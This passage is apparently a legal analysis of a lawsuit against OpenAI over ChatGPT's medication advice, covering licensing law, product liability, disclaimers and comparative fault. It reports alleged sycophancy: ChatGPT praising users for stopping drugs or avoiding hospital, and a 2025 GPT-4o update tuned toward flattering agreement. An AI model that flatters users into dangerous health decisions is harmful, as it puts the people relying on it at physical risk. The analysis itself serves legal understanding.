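OpenAI could even use AB 489 against the section 2052 argument. In 2025 lawmakers put the bill's rules in a chapter headed "Health Advice From Artificial Intelligence", but banned only impersonation. OpenAI could argue that they would not have needed so much narrower a law if section 2052 already outlawed personal medical advice from chatbots. Rosenthal's lawyers could answer that AB 489 leaves the licensing boards' other remedies in place, and that the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed section 2052 among the existing laws the bill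 built on. The committee also warned that AI systems posing as medical authorities might give "dangerous advice about medication interactions". But it did not suggest that an ordinary chatbot was already breaking section 2052, and OpenAI probably has the stronger argument on this point.

### How a licensing rule gets into a private suit

Prosecutors enforce section 2052, and the medical board can ask a court to stop a violation, but neither process compensates an injured patient. The section preserves "any other remedy provided by law" but does not create one, so plaintiffs have to allege the violation as part of a claim that private individuals can already bring. The related suits do this with claims for negligence and under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

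For negligence, they rely on section 669 of California's Evidence Code, which sets out negligence per se. The court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the plaintiff's injury.
3. The injury came from the kind of event that the statute exists to prevent.
4. The plaintiff belongs to the group that the statute protects.

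The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The presumption supports a negligence claim and is not a separate ground for suing.

Tech Justice Law argues that Winters's case meets all four conditions under section 2052 and, as an alternative, under AB 489, so that one version can fail without the other. According to the complaint, section 2052 is meant to prevent harm from medical services provided by people without training or a licence, and to protect members of the public who seek medical care. If ChatGPT's replies count as medical services, Rosenthal could fairly easily show that he suffered that kind of harm and belongs to that group. The dispute would be over the first two conditions.

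The second is a problem for Rosenthal because the lack of a licence may not be what hurt him. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court considered a chiropractor who had practised medicine without a licence and whose patient became paralysed. It held that the missing licence was not evidence of carelessness, because having one would not have changed the treatment. The patient had to show that the treatment itself was unskilful. New York later changed its rule by statute, and California courts never had to follow the decision, but OpenAI could make the same argument. If a court accepted it, Rosenthal would still have to prove that ChatGPT's advice was bad by medical standards, and the licensing theory would have made his case little easier.

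The same distinction applies to a Tech Justice Law statement on the Nelson case. The lawyers argue that a licensed doctor who had done what ChatGPT did would face severe legal consequences. That is probably true, but the doctor would face them for bad care, not for practising without a licence.

A UCL claim does not depend on whether OpenAI was careless. The law's "unlawful" branch lets a private plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law, including laws he could not sue under directly. He must have lost money or property, and he can get restitution or a court order but no compensation for his injury. Michael Lines can point to a straightforward loss because, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, he bought a ChatGPT subscription in 2024. Winters argues instead that he exchanged personal data, which OpenAI used for training, for access to ChatGPT.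 Courts have disagreed about whether giving up data counts as losing property.

It is not known whether Rosenthal paid for ChatGPT. If he did, winning under the UCL might return his subscription fees, but these would be small compared with the cost of weeks in hospital. A court order would matter far more, at least to other users, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers questions about drugs.

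Winters's UCL claim also alleges that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence, on the theory that ChatGPT used open-ended prompts and "clinical empathy" to change Winters's feelings and behaviour. Rosenthal does not appear to have made this claim.

### Whether a private person can sue under AB 489

Health licensing boards enforce AB 489 and can seek injunctions under it. The law does not mention injured users. California courts do not usually infer a private right to sue when a statute does not mention one, so a claim directly under AB 489 would probably fail.

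Bloomberg Law lists a claim under this provision in the suit by Sam Nelson's parents. It is probably a negligence claim like Winters's, since the two complaints share most of their causes of action. Winters's lawyers anticipate the objection by arguing that AB 489 only sets the standard of care, and that section 669 applies whether or not the underlying statute lets anyone sue. This is a sound general account of negligence per se. Lines's complaint is harder to classify because its caption lists "Negligence (Cal. Business Code)" without naming a section.

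### A law of 2026 and events of 2025

The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* gives AB 489's operative date as 1 January 2026. Rosenthal's conversations and hospital stay took place in 2025, as did the injuries to Nelson, Lines and Winters. Winters's complaint gives the same date, although his embolism was in July 2025.

California courts presume that a new statute applies only to later events unless lawmakers clearly provided otherwise, and AB 489 has no such clause. But a law that merely clarifies an older one can apply to earlier events, because the older law had that meaning all along. The Senate committee's analysis supports reading AB 489 as a clarification, since it says the bill "clarifies" that existing rules on titles apply to AI.

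Other documents from the same bill suggest that it changed the law and didn't only clarify it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) described the earlier law as explicitly covering only individuals or corporations that misrepresent themselves as medical providers. The official digest printed with the final text refers to "expanding the scope of existing crimes", and a law that expands a crime does more than clarify it. The clarification argument has some chance for the rule on reserved titles but looks weak for the rule against implying that a licensed human being is involved.

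Section 2052 was in force throughout 2025, so it presents no timing problem. OpenAI also had some notice that the state meant to apply its older laws to AI. The California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* (2025) came out on 13 January 2025, about five months before Rosenthal reportedly began using ChatGPT. The advisory is guidance and does not bind a court, but Rosenthal could cite it if OpenAI claimed that nobody had thought of health AI as a regulated activity.

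### Which state's law protects a user in Washington

If Rosenthal lived in Washington, OpenAI can argue that California's licensing law does not protect him. It would not have that argument if he lived in San Francisco, as Samanyolu Haber reported.

The words "in this state" appear in the first half of section 2052, after "treating the sick or afflicted". The second half, on diagnosing and prescribing, refers to "any person" and does not repeat those words. Rosenthal can therefore argue that a company in San Francisco breaks the law when it prescribes for someone in Seattle. OpenAI would reply that "in this state" applies to the whole sentence.

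Regulators of remote care usually treat medicine as being practised where the patient is. In *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), for example, a California appeal court allowed the prosecution of a Colorado doctor under section 2052 for prescribing an antidepressant over the internet to a young man in California. The same reasoning would place Rosenthal's treatment in Washington and leave Washington to regulate it.

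Washington's licensing law might suit him better in one respect. Its definition of practising medicine includes offering to "advise" a person about a physical or mental condition, which is much easier to apply to a chatbot than "prescribe". But Washington has mostly abolished negligence per se. A jury there may treat a violation of a statute as evidence of negligence, but without the presumption that California provides.

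A California judge would ask whether the two states' laws conflict, what interest each state has in applying its own, and whose interest would suffer more if the other's law applied. Washington has an interest in protecting its patients, and California in controlling what companies do from its territory. OpenAI chose California law to govern its terms of use, which may make it awkward for the company to argue for Washington's, although such a clause does not necessarily cover an injury claim. Courts have let people from other states sue under the UCL when the unlawful conduct took place in California, so Rosenthal would stress that OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT there.

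Winters, who lives in Florida, faces almost the same difficulty. His complaint barely addresses it, stating only that the wrongful conduct occurred in California. Lines lives in California, so a ruling in his case might not settle the question.

### The comparison with practising law

Courts have more experience with software that seems to do a lawyer's job. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled on a web program that prepared bankruptcy petitions. The program chose which property a debtor should claim as exempt from creditors, and its seller advertised it as an expert system. Applying California law, the court held that the seller had practised law without a licence. The advice was personal to the customer, so it did not matter that it came from a computer rather than a human.

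The bankruptcy software case may be Rosenthal's most useful precedent on whether a company can practise a profession through software. But it concerned a different licensing law, and a federal court's reading of state law does not bind California's courts. The bankruptcy program had one purpose, which its seller promoted, whereas ChatGPT answers questions on all kinds of subjects. How OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for health questions in 2025 could therefore matter a good deal.

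Lawmakers can quickly undo such a ruling, as they did in Texas. In 1999 a federal judge there held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and leases, was unlicensed legal practice. Within months the state legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the judgment.

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America made a similar claim about legal advice when it sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. It alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman to challenge a settlement she had already accepted. The insurer was the woman's opponent and had not taken ChatGPT's advice itself. Rosenthal did receive the advice he is suing over, so he fits much more naturally into the group that licensing laws protect.

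### What states and medical boards have done

Pennsylvania has gone furthest against a chatbot company. On 1 May 2026 its medical board asked a state court to stop Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI, from practising medicine unlawfully. Under the statute quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the board does not have to show injury, the hardest part of a case like Rosenthal's. No ruling appears to be public.

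*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a false licence number is central to the Pennsylvania case. White's news organisation, Spotlight PA, gave lists of symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. AB 489 now forbids this kind of conduct in California. Rosenthal would gain little if Pennsylvania won because a bot had posed as a doctor, but much more if the court ruled that the diagnosis itself was medical practice.

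Other states have passed new laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Neither California nor Washington is among them, and a ban on therapy would not necessarily cover advice about drugs. OpenAI could also argue that states would not need new bans if existing licensing laws already applied to chatbots.

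*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah, by contrast, is the first state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, in a pilot run with a company called Doctronic. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted. Renewing a prescription is a smaller step than choosing a drug, because a clinician has already made the original decision. Utah's use of a pilot even for renewals suggests that its officials think software needs the state's permission to prescribe, and OpenAI has no known permission of that kind in California.

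No California board is publicly known to have accused OpenAI of practising medicine. The state's medical board did back AB 489, and it had the new law on its agenda in December 2025 (Medical Board of California, 2025).

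## The argument that ChatGPT was a defective product

Most of the related suits, including those of Scott Winters, Michael Lines and Sam Nelson's parents, rest at least partly on the claim that ChatGPT was a defective product. It is unclear whether Rosenthal makes the same claim, so the argument is known only from the related suits.

A product claim avoids the hardest questions about licences, such as whether a company can "prescribe" through software and whether section 2052 protects a man in Washington. The plaintiff has to show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect was a substantial factor in his injury. Which state's law applies could still matter, because Washington has its own product liability statute and a judge might apply it.

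### A hypothetical exchange

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is stopping a drug his doctor prescribed because it makes him feel flat. ChatGPT replies that he knows his own body best, praises him for taking charge of his health, and offers to plan his first week without the drug. It doesn't mention that stopping suddenly can be dangerous or suggest calling the doctor. Two months earlier, he had told ChatGPT that he became very ill after missing several doses, and the memory feature had saved this. He stops the drug and ends up in hospital.

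This exchange is invented, and Rosenthal's own chats may look quite different.

### The design features that plaintiffs blame

Plaintiffs blame sycophancy more than any other feature, and it accounts for the praise in the hypothetical. Winters's lawyers argue that ChatGPT gave him constant affirmation where a friend or relative might have objected. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight state attorneys general who sued in October also cite sycophancy and list dangerous medical advice among the harms. But those eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they make largely the same accusation.

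The second alleged defect is ChatGPT's memory feature. Tech Justice Law says GPT-4o gained the feature in September 2024 and that OpenAI greatly expanded it in April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on past chats without the user asking it to remember anything. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Winters left it on. The saved notes described him as "faith-centered" and "analytical", and his lawyers argue that ChatGPT used such details to keep his trust. But memory can also make a chatbot safer. In the hypothetical, it held the one fact that should have changed the answer, so the man's grievance would be that ChatGPT failed to use it.

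Plaintiffs also object to the questions at the end of many ChatGPT replies. After interpreting Winters's prostate test, ChatGPT asked whether he wanted "specific strategies to target your situation", and he accepted. After approving a combination of two antidepressants, it offered a step-by-step plan for starting them. His lawyers say OpenAI designed these offers to prolong sessions. Offers of more help are often simply useful, and proof of the motive would have to come from OpenAI's internal documents. Whatever the motive, such an offer can lead ChatGPT from approving a drug to explaining how to take it.

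The last feature is that warnings fade over long use, which Winters's lawyers illustrate with their chart of ChatGPT's referrals to professionals. They list "compressed context windows" among the defects. The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, so in a very long conversation the early material may drop out or survive only as a summary. The model also continues from its own earlier replies, so a long run of agreeable ones makes another more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The chart is weaker evidence than that admission, because Winters's questions became more personal over the same months, which may explain part of the change.

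### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering. It reversed the update about a week later, according to Edelson, the law firm that represents Adam Raine's parents. The BBC reported that one Reddit user claimed at the time that ChatGPT had expressed pride in the user's decision to stop taking medication. This closely resembles the hypothetical exchange, although the claim comes from one person's post.

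OpenAI first explained that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Tech Justice Law quotes the company's admission that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published a longer explanation in early May. It trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy. People often like agreement, so the man in the hypothetical might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that praised him and a thumbs-down to one that sent him back to his doctor. OpenAI also said that memory could make the problem worse in some cases. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but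 the results of its standard tests looked good and its release process included no test for sycophancy, so it released the update.

The episode helps plaintiffs a good deal. It shows that a training decision could change how readily ChatGPT agreed with people, that OpenAI could notice and undo the change within days, and that the company knew of the risk by the end of April 2025.

But if Rosenthal began using ChatGPT in June 2025, as Samanyolu Haber reported, he cannot have received advice from the withdrawn April version. Also in June, ChatGPT praised Winters as "incredibly brave" for staying away from hospital. OpenAI can argue that the April update is unrelated to such replies. Plaintiffs can answer that the replies show that withdrawing the update did not fix the problem, which seems the better reading of Winters's chats if the quotations are representative.

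### What an ordinary consumer would expect

The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect it to be, whether they use it as intended or in some other way that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. Telling a chatbot about one's medication is foreseeable because so many people do it.

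The man in the hypothetical would argue that nobody expects ChatGPT to praise a dangerous decision. Users know that ChatGPT can get a fact wrong, but a tendency to side with them on a medical question is a different fault and harder to notice. OpenAI could reply that chatbots were too new in 2025 for ordinary people to have settled expectations about them.

The company could also try to keep this test from the jury. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited it to cases where jurors can judge the design from everyday experience, without expert help. Anyone can tell that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but it is harder to tell whether it was unsafe to approve stopping a prescribed drug, because the answer depends on the drug. Missing an antacid may cause heartburn, while missing an anti-seizure drug can kill. A judge might well decide that the jurors need a doctor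 to explain this, and have them use the other test instead.

Winters's lawyers write that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions during a mental health crisis", but Winters had a pulmonary embolism. The wording probably comes from the earlier suits over delusions, and it makes their argument harder. They would do better to plead what consumers expect of medical answers.

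### Whether the risks outweigh the benefits

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. California's version favours plaintiffs because, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in his injury, the defendant has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In practice, plaintiffs still propose a safer design, because jurors will want to know what the company should have built.

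The first of two obvious candidates for the hypothetical exchange is for ChatGPT to refuse to discuss stopping a prescribed drug at all. Winters demands something similar, "hard-coded refusals" of questions about diagnosis and treatment. His lawyers argue that the technology exists, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for song lyrics and instructions for making poison. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar proposal in the suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself. His parents argue that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm and had better ways of handling a crisis.

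A blanket refusal would deny help to people who have missed a dose at midnight or want to understand a side effect before calling the doctor, and some of them would turn to worse sources. The comparison with song lyrics is also weak, because a filter can recognise a request for lyrics far more easily than it can recognise bad medical advice.

Under the more persuasive design, ChatGPT would still answer. In the hypothetical, it would acknowledge the side effect, explain that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, bring up the earlier illness, and urge the man to speak to his doctor or a pharmacist before the next dose. Users would lose almost nothing useful. The related suits contain evidence that ChatGPT could do this. In October 2024, it told Winters to consult a healthcare provider about a numb thigh.

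OpenAI's best response is that nobody can program a model to give one particular answer every time. National Law Review suggests that the usual analysis of alternative designs may not fit language models, because no specific piece of code produces a specific output. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why such a system chooses "certain words over others". That is true, but plaintiffs need to show that different training or testing would have made the dangerous reply much rarer, not explain why the model chose each word.

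OpenAI's own results suggest that such a change was feasible. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. California allows evidence of improvements made after an injury in strict liability cases, though generally not to prove negligence. OpenAI could still argue that the methods behind GPT-5 were not ready when GPT-4o gave the advice. The improved model also sometimes still gave sycophantic replies.

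### Failure to warn

A product with a reasonable design can still be defective if its maker did not warn people adequately. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that the risk was known or knowable at the time, that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it, and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in his harm. In negligence, the test is whether a reasonable company would have given the warning.

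ChatGPT carried a notice that it "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information. In the hypothetical, that notice is better suited to a wrong dose than to misplaced approval, because the man may not see anything to check when ChatGPT has agreed with his own decision. It would be more useful to warn users that ChatGPT tends to agree with them, and to do so inside a conversation about stopping medication instead of in small print below it.

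OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have known about the risks. Winters's lawyers cite OpenAI's August 2024 account of GPT-4o's risks, which called for more research on emotional overreliance and on health applications. The April withdrawal is later and more specific evidence. OpenAI explained the withdrawal in a post on its website, but that was a poor substitute for a warning in the app.

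The argument is weakest on whether a warning would have changed anything. Rosenthal had already overruled his doctor, and jurors may doubt that a written warning from a software company would have stopped him. His argument would be stronger if his chats showed him hesitating, as Winters's do. Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he did not need medical help.

OpenAI has denied a duty to warn in a different kind of case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument would not help it much in the hypothetical, where the person at risk announced his plan and OpenAI could have warned him in the next reply.

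### Negligent design and negligent undertaking

Negligent design, unlike strict liability, depends on whether OpenAI was careless. To test for responses like the one in the hypothetical exchange, a careful company might have written several hundred messages from users who were stopping various drugs, run them through the model before release, and counted how often it approved. It would also have repeated some of them late in long conversations, where warnings reportedly fade. If OpenAI never ran such a test, or ran one and ignored a bad result, that would be evidence of negligence. The lack of any release test for sycophancy in April 2025 also suggests negligence.

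A person who takes on someone else's safety work and does it carelessly can be liable to outsiders for negligent undertaking if the carelessness increased the danger to them or if he had taken over a duty that the other party owed them. Winters brings this claim only against Sam Altman. He alleges that Altman took charge of the safety work before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and squeezed months of work into days so that OpenAI could launch a day ahead of a competitor. Winters's lawyers add that the rushed Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, cut the number of banned topics to two.

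Even if all this is true, it would be hard to connect a rushed launch in May 2024 to a reply about medication in mid-2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in between, and Winters's own complaint describes changes in January, March and April 2025. A plaintiff would have to show that the fault in the reply dated from the launch and survived those updates. If GPT-5 gave the advice, the claim would probably fail. The rule has also traditionally covered physical harm, so Altman's lawyers could argue that it does not extend to a mental health crisis like Rosenthal's.

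### Whether a chatbot's answers are a product

OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims. Older cases offer some support for this. Strict liability developed around physical goods such as cars and power tools, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case unrelated to Scott Winters, two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it left some room for treating software as a product when it fails to work as designed.

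The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal trial judge in Florida issued in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was a service. According to National Law Review, the judge treated the chatbot as a product for Garcia's claims because they focused on specific design features. She did not treat the ideas and expressions in its messages as a product.

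That distinction is hard to apply to the hypothetical exchange. "You know your own body best" is an expression, and a claim that it was bad advice looks like the mushroom case. A claim that OpenAI trained the model to agree with its users looks like a design claim, but the only visible sign of that design is the sentence itself. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to stress memory, follow-up questions and missing warnings, which they can describe without relying on the content of any one answer.

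*Garcia* has limited authority in California. The judge applied Florida law in ruling on a motion to dismiss, and in July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal before trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Courts in California have differed on whether product liability law applies to social media. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a state judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. Later that year, a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed function separately. In the coordinated state cases over teenagers' use of social media, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims in October 2023 but allowed a negligence claim to continue.

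No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. The function-by-function approach would help the plaintiffs most, because a judge could treat the memory feature as a product without ruling on everything ChatGPT writes. If the judge in the San Francisco proceeding followed Judge Kuhl instead, plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence and would lose the rule requiring OpenAI to prove that its design's benefits outweighed its risks.

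## OpenAI's defence: information from a tool that is not a doctor

OpenAI has made no known public statement about Rosenthal, and no answer, the court filing in which it would respond to his allegations and list its defences, is public. The best guides to its likely defence are its comments on Scott Winters and Sam Nelson and its court answer to Adam Raine's parents.

### What OpenAI has said in similar cases

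CBS News reported that OpenAI responded to Winters's suit by saying its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. The company's position, put more bluntly in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, is that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Rowe's *OpenAI Is Being Sued After ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI made the same point about Nelson's death and added that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that the company no longer offers.

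Withdrawing a model does not cancel liability for harm it has already done, but it matters more to the court orders that plaintiffs want. Winters, for example, wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, and a judge has less reason to order that now that the company has retired the model from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, from 25 November 2025, is much fuller. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. A news summary, Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, lists lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230 among the defences. OpenAI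 gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot compare those referrals with everything else ChatGPT told him.

OpenAI might argue that Rosenthal decided to disregard the treatment his doctor had prescribed, and discussed that decision with a general-purpose program. It had warned him that the program makes mistakes and does not replace a professional. It could add that nobody at OpenAI examined him, accepted him as a patient or wrote him a prescription. It could also argue that millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, often when nobody else is available, and would lose those answers if a court treated them as medical practice. This is a serious argument, and much of it holds whatever the chats contain. Its weakest point is the claim that ChatGPT only supplied information, because Rosenthal alleges that it told him how to dose his drugs.

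### General information and treatment

OpenAI can again compare ChatGPT to a drug handbook, whose publisher does not treat its readers. ChatGPT also cannot examine a user or check what he types, so OpenAI can argue that the user is responsible for deciding whether an answer fits his case.

Plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT tailored its answers to the user. According to Quartz (2026), Winters alleges that it told him his condition would merit professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. No handbook could set that threshold, because it depends on his symptoms and history. The comparison with a handbook will help OpenAI a good deal if Rosenthal's chats consist mainly of standard dose ranges and lists of side effects, but not much if they contain anything as specific as what Winters alleges.

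OpenAI can also point to its disclaimers. Character Technologies has done so in response to Pennsylvania's claim that its chatbots practised medicine. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the company cites notices in its chats that users should treat everything a character says as fiction and should not rely on characters for professional advice. OpenAI could not call ChatGPT's answers fiction, since it offers them as useful information.

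A disclaimer is a good defence against a charge of impersonation but a weaker one against a claim under section 2052, which a person can violate without posing as a doctor. Winters also alleges that ChatGPT's disclaimers "faded" as he used it more. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* connects this with informed consent, the principle that a patient should understand the risks before agreeing to treatment.

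### The terms of use

A person who opens an OpenAI account agrees to the company's terms of use. In the version in force in 2025, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice". It also capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. On OpenAI's reading, a subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 for weeks in hospital.

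The company has already used the terms in court. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI cited limited liability in its answer to the Raines. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI blaming "improper use of ChatGPT" and noting that its usage policies forbid using the product for suicide or self-harm. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement reported by Carrier Management (2025), he objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

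That objection would be stronger in Rosenthal's case. A company might plausibly say that it never meant its product to be used for planning a suicide, but it would struggle to say the same about medication questions, which it knows people ask in enormous numbers. Under California law, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had rules on tailored medical advice, but a user who asked a question and got an answer had little reason to think he was breaking one.

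The liability cap could fail under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which voids contracts that exempt a person from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". In *Capri v. L.A. Fitness* (2006), a man who slipped by a gym's swimming pool had signed a release of all claims. A California appeal court refused to enforce it against his claim that the gym had broken health and safety statutes. Rosenthal could use the same reasoning if he showed that OpenAI had violated section 2052. His licensing argument might therefore remove the cap as well as support a claim for negligence.

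OpenAI could reply that it has limited its liability rather than excluded it, but $240 would cover almost none of the cost of a long hospital stay. Even when no statute has been violated, California courts generally refuse to enforce releases of liability for gross negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's Supreme Court also struck down a release that a hospital had required from a patient, because people who need an essential service cannot realistically bargain over its terms. It is doubtful that a chatbot is essential in that sense.

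The arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms is the one most likely to affect the case early on. It sends most disputes to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating the account. If OpenAI enforced the clause, Rosenthal would lose his chance of a jury, and the ruling would set no precedent. OpenAI supported coordinating the earlier suits in open court, which is a weak sign that it may not insist on arbitration in Rosenthal's.

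### The user's own choice, and how California divides fault

The argument that Rosenthal brought the crisis on himself will probably appeal to jurors. He had a prescription from someone qualified to write it and, by his own account, disregarded it. OpenAI may go further and argue that this choice was the sole cause of what followed.

Rosenthal would answer that ChatGPT's reassurance made the choice more likely or helped him persist in it. A person's own decision does not normally free a defendant from liability if the defendant's conduct encouraged it. Tech Justice Law makes a similar argument for Winters, saying that ChatGPT led him to rely on it. Samanyolu Haber reported that Rosenthal, too, allegedly came to depend on ChatGPT. But his answer is weaker if he had stopped his medication before he mentioned it to ChatGPT.

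California law lets jurors divide fault between the two sides. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the state has followed pure comparative fault, under which a plaintiff's carelessness reduces his damages in proportion but does not bar his claim, even if he was mostly to blame. The state's Supreme Court extended the rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978).

The following figures are invented. Suppose a jury values Rosenthal's losses at $400,000, with $100,000 for hospital bills and lost wages and $300,000 for distress. If the jury assigned him 60% of the fault and OpenAI 40%, he would receive 40% of $400,000, or $160,000.

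The sum changes if someone else was also at fault. Suppose the jury assigns 50% to Rosenthal, 30% to OpenAI and 20% to a clinician whom he has not sued:

1. Rosenthal's own half comes off the bills and wages, which leaves $50,000. California lets him collect all of it from OpenAI, which can then pursue the clinician for a share.
2. For distress, each party at fault pays only its own percentage. OpenAI owes 30% of $300,000, or $90,000.
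3. OpenAI's total is $140,000.

OpenAI therefore has good reason to look for other people to blame, including anyone who supplied the drugs. Comparative fault may be the defence most likely to succeed, but on its own it would only reduce the damages.

### The defence that AB 316 rules out

Under AB 316, a 2025 California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI could not, for instance, argue that ChatGPT recommended a dose without the company's involvement.

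The law still allows OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen a particular reply, that the reply did not cause the crisis, or that other people share the fault. In practice, these arguments can come close to the one the law bars. OpenAI can argue that nobody could have predicted the answer, but not that it is free of responsibility because the model produced it.

Rosenthal talked to ChatGPT before AB 316 took effect but sued afterwards. He can argue that the law controls what a defendant may plead in any pending case. OpenAI could reply that lawmakers may not take away a defence it had in 2025. The dispute probably matters little in practice, because it is doubtful that California courts would ever have accepted the defence.

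### Whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. It can also defeat a private lawsuit, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for their words. OpenAI seems to have raised this defence in the litigation over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow has told a federal court in that litigation that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

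Character Technologies was the first to try a free-speech defence, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide. Its motion to dismiss, which teaching slides from George Mason University (2026) quote, compared her claims to earlier failed suits over music, films and video games. According to Futurism, Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". But she left open whether they are, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls her approach a "punt".

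The argument does not require a chatbot to have rights, because the company has its own and the Constitution also protects people who want to receive information. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged Judge Conway to let Character Technologies appeal immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information. The argument about recipients' rights is awkward to use against Rosenthal, since OpenAI would be invoking his right to receive advice that he says put him in hospital. It is stronger against an order that would make ChatGPT refuse everyone's questions about treatment.

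#### Books and professional advice

If ChatGPT's answers are speech, the outcome may depend on whether they are more like a book or a consultation. Courts protect publishers strongly. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott* (1988), a federal court in Maryland refused to hold a publisher liable for the contents of a nursing textbook after a nursing student injured herself with a constipation remedy she had found in it. The court in the mushroom encyclopedia case also ruled for the publisher, and added that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

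A patient whose doctor tells him to take ten times the right dose can sue for malpractice, even though the doctor has also only spoken. The usual explanation is that a professional applies his judgement to one person who relies on it. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about investment newsletters, Justice Byron White wrote that a person practises a profession when he exercises judgement for a client "in the light of the client's individual needs and circumstances". His opinion was a concurrence and does not bind other courts, but they have often used the distinction.

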